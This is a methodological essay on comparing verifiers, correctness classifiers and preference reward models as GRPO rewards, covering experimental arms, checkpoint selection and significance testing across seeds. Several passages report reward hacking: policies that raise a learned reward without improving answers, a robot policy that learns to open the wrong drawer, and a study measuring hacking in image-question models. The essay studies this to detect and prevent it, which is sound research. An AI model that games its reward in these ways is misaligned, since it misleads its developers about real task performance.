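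Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, make a similar claim about training a model to judge answers. They run GRPO on equal numbers of judgements of a presumed correct answer and a presumed wrong one, and describe the combined gradient as equivalent to DPO's when the model judges both about equally well. Their derivation also treats the gradient for the verdict "wrong" as the negative of the gradient for "correct", which is exact only when the model gives each verdict a probability of one half. The resemblance to DPO is therefore loose once the model has learned to judge. For a model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer, the exact weights are 2 on the correct answer and 0.5 on the wrong one, rather than equal.

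Wu and colleagues also tested GRPO with groups of two. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the correct response an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one −1 if the labels differ, and gives both zero if they match. The other response is wrong with probability 1 − p and correct with probability p, so the average advantage is 1 − p for a correct response and −p for an incorrect one, the same as the mean-centred rewards. Over five combinations of model and training set and five mathematics tests, average accuracy was 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of 16, which used eight times as many responses. This is good evidence that fresh pairs can provide most of the training signal. It does not test DPO's logistic weights or its stored data, because GRPO with groups of two uses neither.

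### What pairs discard

**Ties.** Eight responses make 28 pairs, and in the cookie problem 16 of them are ties between two correct or two wrong answers. Prompts where every response has the same label yield no preference pairs, but GRPO gets no reward signal from them either. A correctness classifier can still learn from eight wrong answers to a hard prompt.

A single pair does not show the pass rate, because it looks the same whether the model solved the prompt once or seven times in eight attempts. Counting the distinct chosen responses in the full set of pairs could recover k, the number of correct attempts, but the loss does not directly use that count.

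Scores from Bradley–Terry training are not necessarily comparable across prompts, because the training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting this zero point does not change the optimal policy. Suppose seven of eight answers to an easy prompt are correct, but only one of eight answers to a hard prompt is. A correctness classifier that learned only each prompt's difficulty would output about 0.875 for the easy prompt and 0.125 for the hard one. Training on pairs does not push a reward model to score responses to the easy prompt higher.

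The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores does not matter if the trained scorer only ranks responses to the same prompt, or supplies rewards to GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean. It matters when a system compares scores between prompts or with a fixed threshold, for example to accept every answer that scores above 0.5, to decline to answer when all the scores are low, or to find the prompts that the model still fails. It can also matter under PPO, where the value model must learn each prompt's offset before its baseline is useful. For these uses, the experimenter should keep the original labels, because the pairs alone cannot restore a common scale.

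## Separating what a signal says from the form it takes

Running GRPO once with a verifier and once with a preference reward model changes three things at the same time. The signal changes from whether an answer is correct to which answers a judge prefers. The labels change from verdicts on single responses to comparisons between responses. The score changes from a check against a reference to a model's estimate from the text alone. If the verifier run does better, any of these changes could be the reason. The remedy would be different judgements in the first case, a different loss in the second and a better network in the third.

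What a reward signal measures can vary independently of the form it takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists task verifiers, along with human annotators and AI feedback, as possible sources of preference labels. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore learn from preferences based on correctness, so an experiment can change one property at a time.

### Four arms for one GRPO run

All four arms use the same GRPO settings, starting checkpoint and prompts. Only the scorer changes:

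| Arm | Scorer | What the scorer learned from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Verifier | Nothing, since it checks the reference answer |
| B | Correctness classifier | Single responses with the verifier's labels |
| C | Bradley–Terry model | Pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, with the correct one as the chosen response |
| D | Bradley–Terry model | The same pairs, with the response that a judge prefers as the chosen one |

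The difference between A and B is how much worse the results get when a learned estimate replaces the check. The difference between B and C comes from the pairwise form. The difference between C and D comes from the judgements, because C and D use the same network, loss and pairs.

To build the arms, the experimenter turns the verifier's labels into pairs as described earlier, using responses from the starting model. The experimenter trains the classifier on the individual responses in those pairs and the first Bradley–Terry model on the pairs themselves. A judge who cannot see the reference answer picks the better response in each pair, and the second Bradley–Terry model is trained on those choices. All three networks start from the same weights.

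Here are four answers to the cookie problem with invented scores, and the GRPO advantages in brackets:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well laid out | 1 (+1.00) | 2.2 (+1.17) | 5.2 (+1.17) | 2.5 (+1.34) |
| Correct, terse | 1 (+1.00) | 1.4 (+0.72) | 4.4 (+0.72) | 0.5 (−0.45) |
| Wrong, well laid out | 0 (−1.00) | −0.8 (−0.54) | 2.2 (−0.54) | 1.5 (+0.45) |
| Wrong, terse | 0 (−1.00) | −2.2 (−1.35) | 0.8 (−1.35) | −0.5 (−1.34) |

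Every score in C is 3 higher than in B. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so B and C produce the same update. In D, the judge scores a wrong answer above a correct one because the wrong answer is clearly laid out, so GRPO makes that wrong answer more likely.

### Details that can spoil the contrasts

The scores for B in this table are logits, log(p/(1 − p)), because a Bradley–Terry score is also on a logit scale. Using the probabilities p that a classifier usually reports would add another difference between B and C. Suppose a classifier gives four responses probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01. GRPO turns the probabilities into advantages of about +1.10 and +0.89 for the first two, but it turns the logits into +1.28 and +0.61. The best response gets 1.2 times the weight of the second with probabilities and 2.1 times with logits. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this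 difference, because the logit is not a linear function of the probability.

The networks should also train on different prompts from those GRPO uses. A classifier that has seen many labelled solutions to the cookie problem can memorise that the answer is 6. It would then work like a verifier with a reference answer, and the experiment would underestimate the harm from learning the grader.

Prompts where every response has the same label are useful to the classifier but not to a pairwise model. Dropping them keeps the training data of B and C equal, but it also takes away an advantage of single labels. Training a second classifier on all the labelled responses would show how large that advantage is.

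The design also omits the judge's preferences between two correct answers or between two wrong ones, which may be much of what a reward model adds in ordinary use. With two correct and six wrong answers to the cookie problem, D learns only from the 12 of 28 possible pairs that match a correct answer with a wrong one. An extra arm trained on judgements of all 28 pairs would include the omitted preferences, but it couldn't replace D because it would change the pairs as well as the judgements.

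### Masking groups where the verifier's scores all match

Arm A learns nothing from groups with zero variance under the verifier, but arms B, C and D train on them. An arm with a mediocre classifier could therefore beat the verifier arm simply because it makes more updates.

The control is to run the verifier in every arm and set all advantages to zero in any group where it gives every response the same score. With this mask, all four arms learn only from groups where the verifier's scores differ. Running B, C and D without the mask as well measures the effect of the extra updates with each scorer. That makes seven conditions, or 21 runs with three seeds each. The masked arms are useful only for diagnosis, since anyone who can run the verifier on every response could also use it as the reward.

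### Reporting how often preferences agree with correctness

The agreement rate is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the judge prefers the correct response. In the example above, it is three out of four if we treat D's scores as the judge's choices. C and D use the same pairs, so 75% agreement means that a quarter of D's labels are the reverse of C's. At 100%, the two arms would be identical, and the experiment couldn't show any effect of preferences.

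The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. If the judge picked the wrong response at random in a quarter of the pairs, a Bradley–Terry model with enough data would still learn to score correct answers higher, by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 points. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would remove most of the effect of the smaller gap. If the judge instead consistently preferred a neat layout, the model would learn the wrong order, and more data wouldn't correct it. Comparing D with a copy of C that has a quarter of its pairs reversed at random would separate the two cases. Both have the same agreement rate, so any difference between them comes from the pattern in the judge's choices.

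The pairs used to measure agreement should come from one model. *AceMath* (2024), which trained mathematical models and reward models, reports that one Skywork reward model picked the correct solution 96.9% of the time on RewardBench, which pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from GPT-4. On RewardMath, which offers a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 and nine incorrect ones from other models, the same reward model succeeded only 22.2% of the time. More candidates make the task harder, but a model that ranked the correct solution above each wrong one 96.9% of the time, independently, would still succeed on about 75% of problems. Much of the Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench therefore probably came from recognising the human style.

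### Why DPO on the pairs is not a clean substitute

DPO could train the policy directly on the pairs from C or D, but that would also change the algorithm, including the weights on the pairs and the use of stored responses.

The use of stored responses alone can produce a large difference. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, every method trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with labels from the same verifier. They also varied how often DPO drew new responses from the current model:

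| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, stored responses | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, model refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, model refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

DPO with fresh responses did as well as GRPO, even though it learned from pairs. This suggests that learning from pairs does not explain why stored-response DPO scored 4.4 points below GRPO on MATH-500, which a comparison of those two methods alone could not have shown. The standard errors on MATH-500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, and they cover only the sampling of answers, not differences between training runs.

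This is also the best available test of the pairwise form in policy training. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or average over tokens, so its update is proportional to that of equally weighted pairs. Online DPO adds the logistic weights and uses one random pair per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair, and then adding the GRPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference. At least for this model and verifier, the pairwise form seems to matter little when the responses are freshly sampled.

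When the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to open-ended requests, online DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 (62.8 versus 59.1 for GRPO), but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard (54.3 versus 50.4). The two algorithms also received different information, since GRPO used every score and DPO used only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

DPO also has settings that GRPO lacks. On mathematics, response length collapsed when the team kept DPO's reference model fixed instead of updating it with the policy. DPO runs also often failed suddenly, but did so less often after the team raised a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Using the same configuration for both algorithms could therefore severely impair one of them for reasons unrelated to the pairs.

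A poor DPO result is weak evidence against using the same preference pairs to train a reward model, because the pairs can improve a model's scoring while making it a worse policy. V-STaR (Hosseini et al.) used DPO to train a model to rank solutions, then tested whether the model could also write them. Over 2,000 updates, the model became substantially more accurate at choosing among 64 GSM8K solutions, but its ability to solve the problems itself began to fall after only a small number of updates.

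### What published work shows about the learned grader and its form

The comparisons that come closest to A, B and C test the scorers by selection. Each scorer picks one of several finished answers, and no policy trains on its scores. The *AceMath* team drew eight responses to each problem from a pool of 64 written by eight models, repeated the draw with 100 random seeds, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests:

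| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 77.2 |
| 72B Bradley–Terry model trained on correctness pairs | 69.5 |
| 72B classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same data | 68.7 |
| Most common answer | 65.0 |

Replacing the perfect checker with a classifier lowers performance by 8.5 points, and changing the classifier to the pairwise form recovers 0.9. At 7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model again beat the cross-entropy classifier and a network trained by regression, though all the losses tested were within about 0.6 points of each other. If training behaved like selection, the A–B contrast would be much larger than B–C. It is far from certain that training does behave this way, since wrong labels hurt selection much more than training in Hou's runs with flipped labels, described earlier.

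The data in this comparison suited the pairwise form because the team had dropped every problem whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, which would have given the classifier extra labels. The team's pairwise loss averages over all the pairs for a problem but needs each response's score only once. Training C on each pair separately gave about the same accuracy but took 3.7 times as long as processing a problem's whole group of responses together.

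*V-STaR* appears to show a larger benefit from pairs than *AceMath* does. Hosseini and colleagues trained one scorer with DPO and another as a correctness classifier, using the same labelled solutions. On GSM8K, the classifier stopped making good use of additional candidates beyond four. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it fell behind the DPO-trained scorer with more than 16 candidates. But the two scorers also computed their scores differently. The DPO-trained model ranked a solution by the probability it gave to the whole text, while the classifier learned a separate prediction of correctness. *AceMath* changed only the loss, so its small difference is the better estimate of the effect of pairing.

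Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) report the opposite result in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They simulated a preference judge with an existing reward model and added errors, which were more common when the two responses were close in quality. One scorer learned from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Another, a classifier, treated every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative, ignoring the pairings. Each scorer then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better and lost less accuracy as errors increased, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

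Label noise could explain why these results differ. *AceMath* labeled responses by checking their answers and tried to filter out false negatives, so its labels were probably cleaner than most of the simulated preferences. If noise is the explanation, the pairwise form would help with correctness labels but hurt with noisier preference labels, and the B–C contrast would not carry over to preferences. A fifth arm, using a classifier trained on the chosen and rejected responses from D, would test this. With B, C and D, it would form a two-by-two design that crosses the kind of label (correctness or preference) with its form (single or pairwise).

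Splitting pairs into single labels means something different in each row of that design. A correct answer remains correct whatever it is paired with, but a mediocre response may be chosen over a poor one and rejected in favor of a good one, so its label depends partly on its partner. Sun and colleagues interpret their classifier's output as the chance that a response would beat a randomly chosen one.

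They also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing function of the true reward gives the same best response. That is true of selection, but GRPO also uses the distances between scores, so two scorers with identical rankings can produce different updates, as the example with probabilities and logits shows. A tie between B and C in a best-of-500 test would therefore not guarantee a tie in GRPO.

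Another of their experiments suggests a way to give C more of the data available to B. Comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. With a verifier, a correct answer to one problem could be paired with a wrong answer to another, even if every response to each problem had the same label. Such pairs would also give the scores a common zero point across prompts. The risk is that the network learns which problems are easy, and GRPO would subtract that information.

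Single labels can also train a policy without a separate scorer. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss that learns from responses marked desirable or undesirable, and in its own experiments it matched or outperformed preference-based methods. *MR-Align* (2025) explains that this loss compares each response with a baseline, while DPO compares it with the other response in its pair. Running both losses on the same verifier-labelled responses would compare single labels with pairs for training the policy directly, but the losses also differ in other ways, including how they treat good and bad responses.

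The Bradley–Terry loss is only one way to learn from pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader family that gives each response a distribution over possible rewards. A difference between B and C might therefore not hold for other ways of learning from pairs.

None of these studies includes the GRPO comparison, which would train the same policy once on a classifier and once on a Bradley–Terry model built from the same correctness labels. Gao and colleagues tested a classifier in PPO, but they always added it to the success reward, so it doesn't fill arm B either.

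### Many mathematical reward models belong in arm C

In mathematics, a study that compares a verifier with a reward model often isn't comparing correctness with preference, because the reward model is also trained on correctness. The AceMath reward models learned from 356,000 problems, each with six responses labelled correct or incorrect. For most of this data, *AceMath* sampled four responses per problem from each of 14 language models and compared their answers with those of GPT-4o-mini. The loss then trained the reward models to score every correct response above every incorrect one, without a judge deciding which response was better.

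This only approximates C, because GPT-4o-mini's answers can be wrong and the team used another reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, to choose which responses to keep. They took the correct examples from the responses this reward model scored highest and the incorrect ones from those it scored lowest, to avoid correct answers that the checker had misread. This selection raised the 7B model's accuracy only from 67.1 to 67.4, but it made the training data depend partly on the reward model's scores.

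HERO's reward-model arm uses the 7B version, and Tao and colleagues state that most reward models for mathematical reasoning are trained on checkable problems. HERO's comparison of its two single sources is therefore closest to A against C. When the training data is easy to verify, the verifier leads by 1.9 points on the easy tests. This lead combines the loss from using a learned, pairwise grader with the gain from that grader's extra updates, and it provides almost no evidence about human preferences.

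This suggests another reason the HERO and Tülu 3 results differ. Tülu 3 added a reward model trained on general preferences, which is closer to D, while HERO added one trained on correctness. But the match between reward model and task can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found little benefit from a correctness classifier.

A reward model from arm C can still judge answers differently from the verifier that supplied its labels, particularly when the answers are unfamiliar. Tao and colleagues tried four thresholds for turning the AceMath model's scores into correct-or-incorrect verdicts on their HardVerify-Math responses. The best threshold gave 75.6% accuracy, while the best rule-based checker reached 83.7%. An experimenter should therefore report how well both C's reward model and D's judge agree with correctness.

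The nearest comparison of C against D within one GRPO setup comes from Aggarwal and colleagues' runs on hard-to-verify problems, where the AceMath reward model and a more general Skywork model each raised the policy's score by less than one point. Gains this small leave little room for a difference between the two. The reward models were also trained on different data, and about half of Skywork's was mathematical, so even this more general model had probably learned something about correctness.

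A proper C–D comparison needs two networks trained on the same pairs, and none of these studies includes them. Adding the comparison would not take much more work, because anyone who has built C already has the responses. D needs only a judge's choices and one more reward model before the GRPO runs.

### Ratings and rankings are different questions

Converting a verifier's labels into pairs can't change which response is correct, but asking a person or a language-model judge for a comparison instead of a rating can change the judgement.

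In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same responses. For ratings, judges scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. For rankings, they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings and compared them with the judges' direct rankings. The two disagreed in 58% of comparisons by people and 59.4% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

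These figures are higher than they would be if they counted only outright reversals. A pair also counts as a disagreement if the ratings are equal but the judge prefers one response in the direct comparison, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6. The responses with inconsistent feedback were also closer in quality. But people also tended to give denser responses higher ratings, while favouring accuracy in direct comparisons.

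The difference carried over to the reward models. The researchers trained one on ratings and one on rankings, and used each to choose the best of several responses. Evaluation by rankings strongly favoured the ranking-trained model. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the ranking-trained model's choices gained 11.2 points in win rate over the base model, and the rating-trained model's gained 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively.

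For arm D, this means choosing whether to ask for ratings or direct comparisons before collecting the data. The Tülu 3 team built its pairs from GPT-4o's ratings, and direct comparisons of the same responses might have produced quite different pairs. Training one version of D on each kind of data would show whether the choice affects the policy. The order in which the judge sees the responses also matters, so Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. This is a sensible rule for any language-model judge.

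A judge can also report how much better one response is than another, but Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding this information can make the recovered ranking more accurate. Their result covers graded comparisons without ties, when a simple counting method ranks the items and there are enough comparisons.

Suppose one item wins 70% of its comparisons with another. If every win counts as 1 and every loss as −1, the average outcome is 0.4 and the variance is 0.84. The squared average divided by the variance, which measures how clearly the data shows which item is better, is 0.190. Now suppose the judge grades each win or loss as slight (±1) or strong (±2), with equal probability. The average rises to 0.6 and the variance to 2.14, so the ratio falls to 0.168. The graded scores would need about 13% more comparisons to show equally clearly which item is better.

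The result depends on an assumption in Xu and colleagues' model that the real difference between two items affects which one wins but, given the winner, doesn't affect whether the win is slight or strong. Under this assumption, the strengths are pure noise. If judges report strong preferences more often when the difference is large, the strengths contain information, and discarding them could make the ranking worse. An experimenter who collects graded preferences can check this on a sample of repeated judgements by testing whether judges agree more often on pairs with stronger preferences.

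## Scoring the arms and deciding whether they differ

Each arm trains on a different score, so no training reward ranks them neutrally. Ranking by either the verifier or the reward model favours the arm trained on it.

### Scoring every arm with every grader

It is fairer to score every arm's final responses with every reward used in training, and with at least one grader that no arm trained on. These scores are invented:

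| Arm | Verifier (% correct) | Reward model (average score) | Outside grader (% good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (untrained) | 50 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Reward model | 52 | 3.0 | 49 |
| Verifier | 58 | 1.2 | 55 |
| Both | 60 | 2.4 | 57 |

The reward-model arm has the highest reward-model score, but the other two graders score it barely above the untrained model. Its training mostly raised the reward-model score without improving the answers. If the outside grader had given it 57, the reward model would probably be rewarding something useful that the verifier misses.

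The interaction also depends on the grader. It is 0 when scored by the verifier, −0.8 by the reward model and +1 by the outside grader, so the experimenter should name the main measure before seeing any results. Average reward-model scores are comparable only if every arm answers the same prompts.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, scored their arms this way. They used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All three of their rewards were verifiers:

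- Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference word for word, and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "6 cookies", the answer "6 cookies each" gets 0.8, and the wrong answer "9 cookies" still gets 0.5.
- The third reward is token-F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference.

They scored every arm by exact match, by token-F1 and by a looser test that no arm trained on, which checks whether the answer contains the reference anywhere. These are averages over seven sets of questions and three training runs, in percent:

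| Training reward | Exact match | Token-F1 | Contains the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Token-F1 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Token-F1 with floor | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.3 |

The exact-match arm came last on all three measures, including the one it trained on. A biased choice of grader can't explain that result.

Training curves would have been a poor substitute for these scores. Early in training, all three arms gave exactly correct answers 4.5–4.8% of the time, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. The reward with the floor was highest because it gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers.

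A grader used to compare arms must play no part in training them. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, and used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether responses were reward hacking. This judge played no part in training in their safety experiments, but in a separate experiment on charts, one reward used it to check whether a response matched the image. The measured hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% with that reward. Because the judge had also supplied part of the reward, a judge from another model family, or human readers, would give better evidence of the drop.

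Yao and colleagues also propose a useful way to combine two graders. They take the responses that the training reward scores above the starting model's response to the same question, and compute the share that the outside judge labels as hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all responses, the training reward is favoring hacking responses.

### Choosing checkpoints without favouring an arm

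Even with a neutral final grader, the verifier can still favour its own arm if the experimenter uses it to choose checkpoints. Suppose each arm saves two checkpoints, with these invented scores:

| Arm and step | Verifier | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier arm, step 100 | 55 | 52 |
| Verifier arm, step 300 | 60 | 58 |
| Reward-model arm, step 100 | 54 | 53 |
| Reward-model arm, step 300 | 52 | 59 |

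Selecting each arm's checkpoint by verifier score gives step 300 for the verifier arm and step 100 for the reward-model arm. The outside grader scores these checkpoints 58 and 53, so the verifier arm appears to lead by 5 points. But this compares a nearly finished version of one model with an early version of the other. When both arms are graded at step 300, the reward-model arm leads by 1 point.

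Choosing each arm's checkpoint by its own reward is no better, because it would score a reward-hacking arm at its most hacked. Scoring every arm at a final step fixed in advance avoids both problems. Experimenters who choose among checkpoints should use a neutral grader's scores on questions that are not in the final test.

Jayadas and colleagues had no separate set of questions for choosing checkpoints. For each run, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on the same tests they used for the comparison. They acknowledge that this inflates the scores, perhaps by different amounts in different arms. They also acknowledge that only the largest single-seed gap between token-F1 and exact match, 6.9 points, is clearly bigger than this inflation.

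### Counting failures by kind

The average score can rise in both arms of an experiment while one arm also becomes more harmful. Luo and colleagues found this in their main experiment, where a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. One arm's reward came from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the chance of success from eight camera images. The other arm's reward came from the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. This reward works like a verifier but gives partial credit.

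Both arms used the same PPO setup, starting policy and budget of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Luo and colleagues trained five policies per reward and scored each at the final round, on the same 512 test attempts. The simulator counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in each outcome, calculated from the reported changes:

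| Outcome | Before training | Robometer | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 47.6 | 53.2 |

Success rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and by 13.9 with task completion. Judged by success alone, both rewards worked and task completion was slightly better, though the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero. But wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points with Robometer and by only 1.6 with task completion. This 9.2-point difference (interval ±3.8) persisted at every threshold the team tried between 5 and 40 mm.

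In 120 trials on a real robot for each reward, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time and the task-completion policies 10.0%. The starting policy did so in 8.3% of its trials.

Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. That figure was high because 83% of the failures were of the "other" kind, and Robometer scored successes above those 91.4% of the time. The remaining 17% were wrong-object failures, and it scored successes above those only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.83 × 91.4 + 0.17 × 53.9 ≈ 85.0.

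Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only the starting policy's attempts. It follows from the formula for the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. For any kind of outcome c with probability p(c), as training begins to move the policy away from its starting point,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common during training if its average reward is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 on Robometer's scale, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so they should increase, even though successes averaged slightly more. When an outcome mainly replaces one other outcome, as on a block-stacking task, its average reward is compared with that outcome's alone. This check predicted the right direction in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training.

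The same check would work for language models. Before training, the experimenter could sort the starting model's responses into correct answers, neat wrong answers, refusals and unfinished answers, then see which kinds get above-average reward. The formula is exact only for a small amount of optimisation, so the experimenter should also count each kind after training.

Counting failures also helps explain why the exact-match search agent did worst. On questions that needed several linked facts, 22.8% of its attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, it was the most accurate of the three, at 38.6%. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because each arm finished a different set of questions, but the exact-match agent seems to have scored worst more because it failed to finish than because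 it answered incorrectly.

### Repeating the training as well as the test

An evaluation seed controls the randomness in a test, such as the sampling of answers. A training seed controls the randomness in a training run, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of responses. Testing one model with eight evaluation seeds gives a precise score for that model, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

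Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with three more runs per reward on another machine, for a total of eight. Success rose by 8.4 to 11.7 points in the Robometer runs and by 11.7 to 17.6 points in the task-completion runs, with standard deviations of about 1.2 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is s = 1.5 points in every arm of a four-arm experiment. With n runs per arm, the standard errors are:

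| Estimate | Formula | 1 run per arm | 3 runs per arm | 12 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | s/√n | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Difference between two arms | s√(2/n) | 2.12 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Interaction | 2s/√n | 3.00 | 1.73 | 0.87 |

The interaction has the largest error because it adds and subtracts four averages. Measuring it as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs.

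With three runs per arm, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is ±2.0 points for a main effect, ±2.8 for a difference between two arms and ±4.0 for the interaction. The invented interaction of −4 from the first four-arm example would be at the edge of what 12 runs could distinguish from zero.

HERO's published results include no repeated training runs. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each interaction calculated earlier would have a standard error of 3.0, and all of them, from −4.5 to +4.3, would be within two standard errors of zero.

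Error comes from the choice of test attempts as well as from the spread between runs. Over all eight runs per reward, success rose 4.5 points less with Robometer than with task completion. The spread between those runs alone would give an interval of about ±1.7 points, but Luo and colleagues report ±3.3. They tested every policy on the same 512 attempts, and a different 512 might have suited one arm better. More training runs would not reduce the error from the choice of attempts.

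Their method, a bootstrap, accounts for both sources. It draws runs at random from each arm, with replacement, and also draws a new set of test attempts that all the policies share. It then recalculates the difference. It repeats this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For a language model, test questions would replace the test attempts. With only three runs per arm to draw from, the bootstrap probably gives intervals that are too narrow.

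### What three runs can establish

A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. If the reward made no difference, the labels on the runs would be arbitrary, and every way of splitting the runs into two groups would be equally likely. The test calculates the difference between the groups for every split and finds the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Suppose every run in one arm beats every run in the other. Only the real split and its mirror image give a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. No result could give a lower one:

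| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

Luo and colleagues report p = 0.008 for wrong-object failures with five runs per arm and p = 0.0002 with eight. These are the lowest p-values possible with that many runs, so in both comparisons every Robometer run had a larger increase than every task-completion run.

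A four-arm experiment can reach lower p-values for main effects, even with three runs per arm. To test the verifier's effect, the experimenter reshuffles the verifier labels separately among the six runs without the reward model and the six with it. There are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to do this, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/400 = 0.005. The interaction has no equally simple exact test, because reshuffling the labels would remove the main effects as well.

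When every arm uses the same training seeds, the arms can also be ranked within each seed. In the search-agent experiment, the three arms shared the order of the training data within each seed, and exact match ranked last with all three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, the chance that one particular arm would rank last every time is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 0.037. The chance that any one of the three arms would rank last every time is 3/27, or 0.11. Jayadas and colleagues report both figures. They argue for 0.037 because the experiment was designed to test exact match, but they had not registered a prediction that it would lose, and an earlier pilot had suggested that a different arm would.

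The ranking test also does not account for the size of the gaps. Token-F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, an average of 3.3 with a standard error of 1.8. A paired t-test on these differences gives p ≈ 0.20. Exact match was probably worse at that point in training, but with only three seeds, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

### A ranking that changes with the stopping point

The search-agent runs also had different lengths, because the team had a limited amount of computing time. The runs with seed 42 could use checkpoints up to step 180, those with seed 43 up to step 230 and those with seed 44 up to step 312, which is about one pass through the training data. Jayadas and colleagues therefore compared the arms in two ways. One used the best checkpoint up to step 180 for every seed, and the other used the best checkpoint within each seed's full length. These are the exact-match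 scores in percent:

| Training reward | Average, up to step 180 | Average, full length | Seed 44, up to step 180 | Seed 44, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with floor | 30.7 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| Token-F1 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 35.2 |
| Exact match | 27.1 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 31.8 |

The two token-F1 rewards swap places, which means little because they were only 0.2 or 0.3 points apart. The change in seed 44 matters more, because exact match was last by 5.9 points at step 180 but passed token-F1 with the floor in the full run.

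One explanation is that the model learns more slowly with exact match. With five responses per question and few exact matches, all the responses in many groups would get the same reward, and those groups would produce no update. Token-F1 would still produce updates in many of them because the wrong answers share different numbers of words with the reference. The team did not record how often groups had identical rewards, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, exact match might catch up in longer runs and would be the worst reward only in short ones.

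Only seed 44 ran to the end, so its late recovery could also be specific to that seed. Running all nine models to step 312 would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter should plot every arm's score throughout training and, if two curves cross, state the number of training steps with the result.

### Collapsed runs are results

A run that collapses is evidence about its reward, so leaving it out of the average makes an unstable reward look better than it is.

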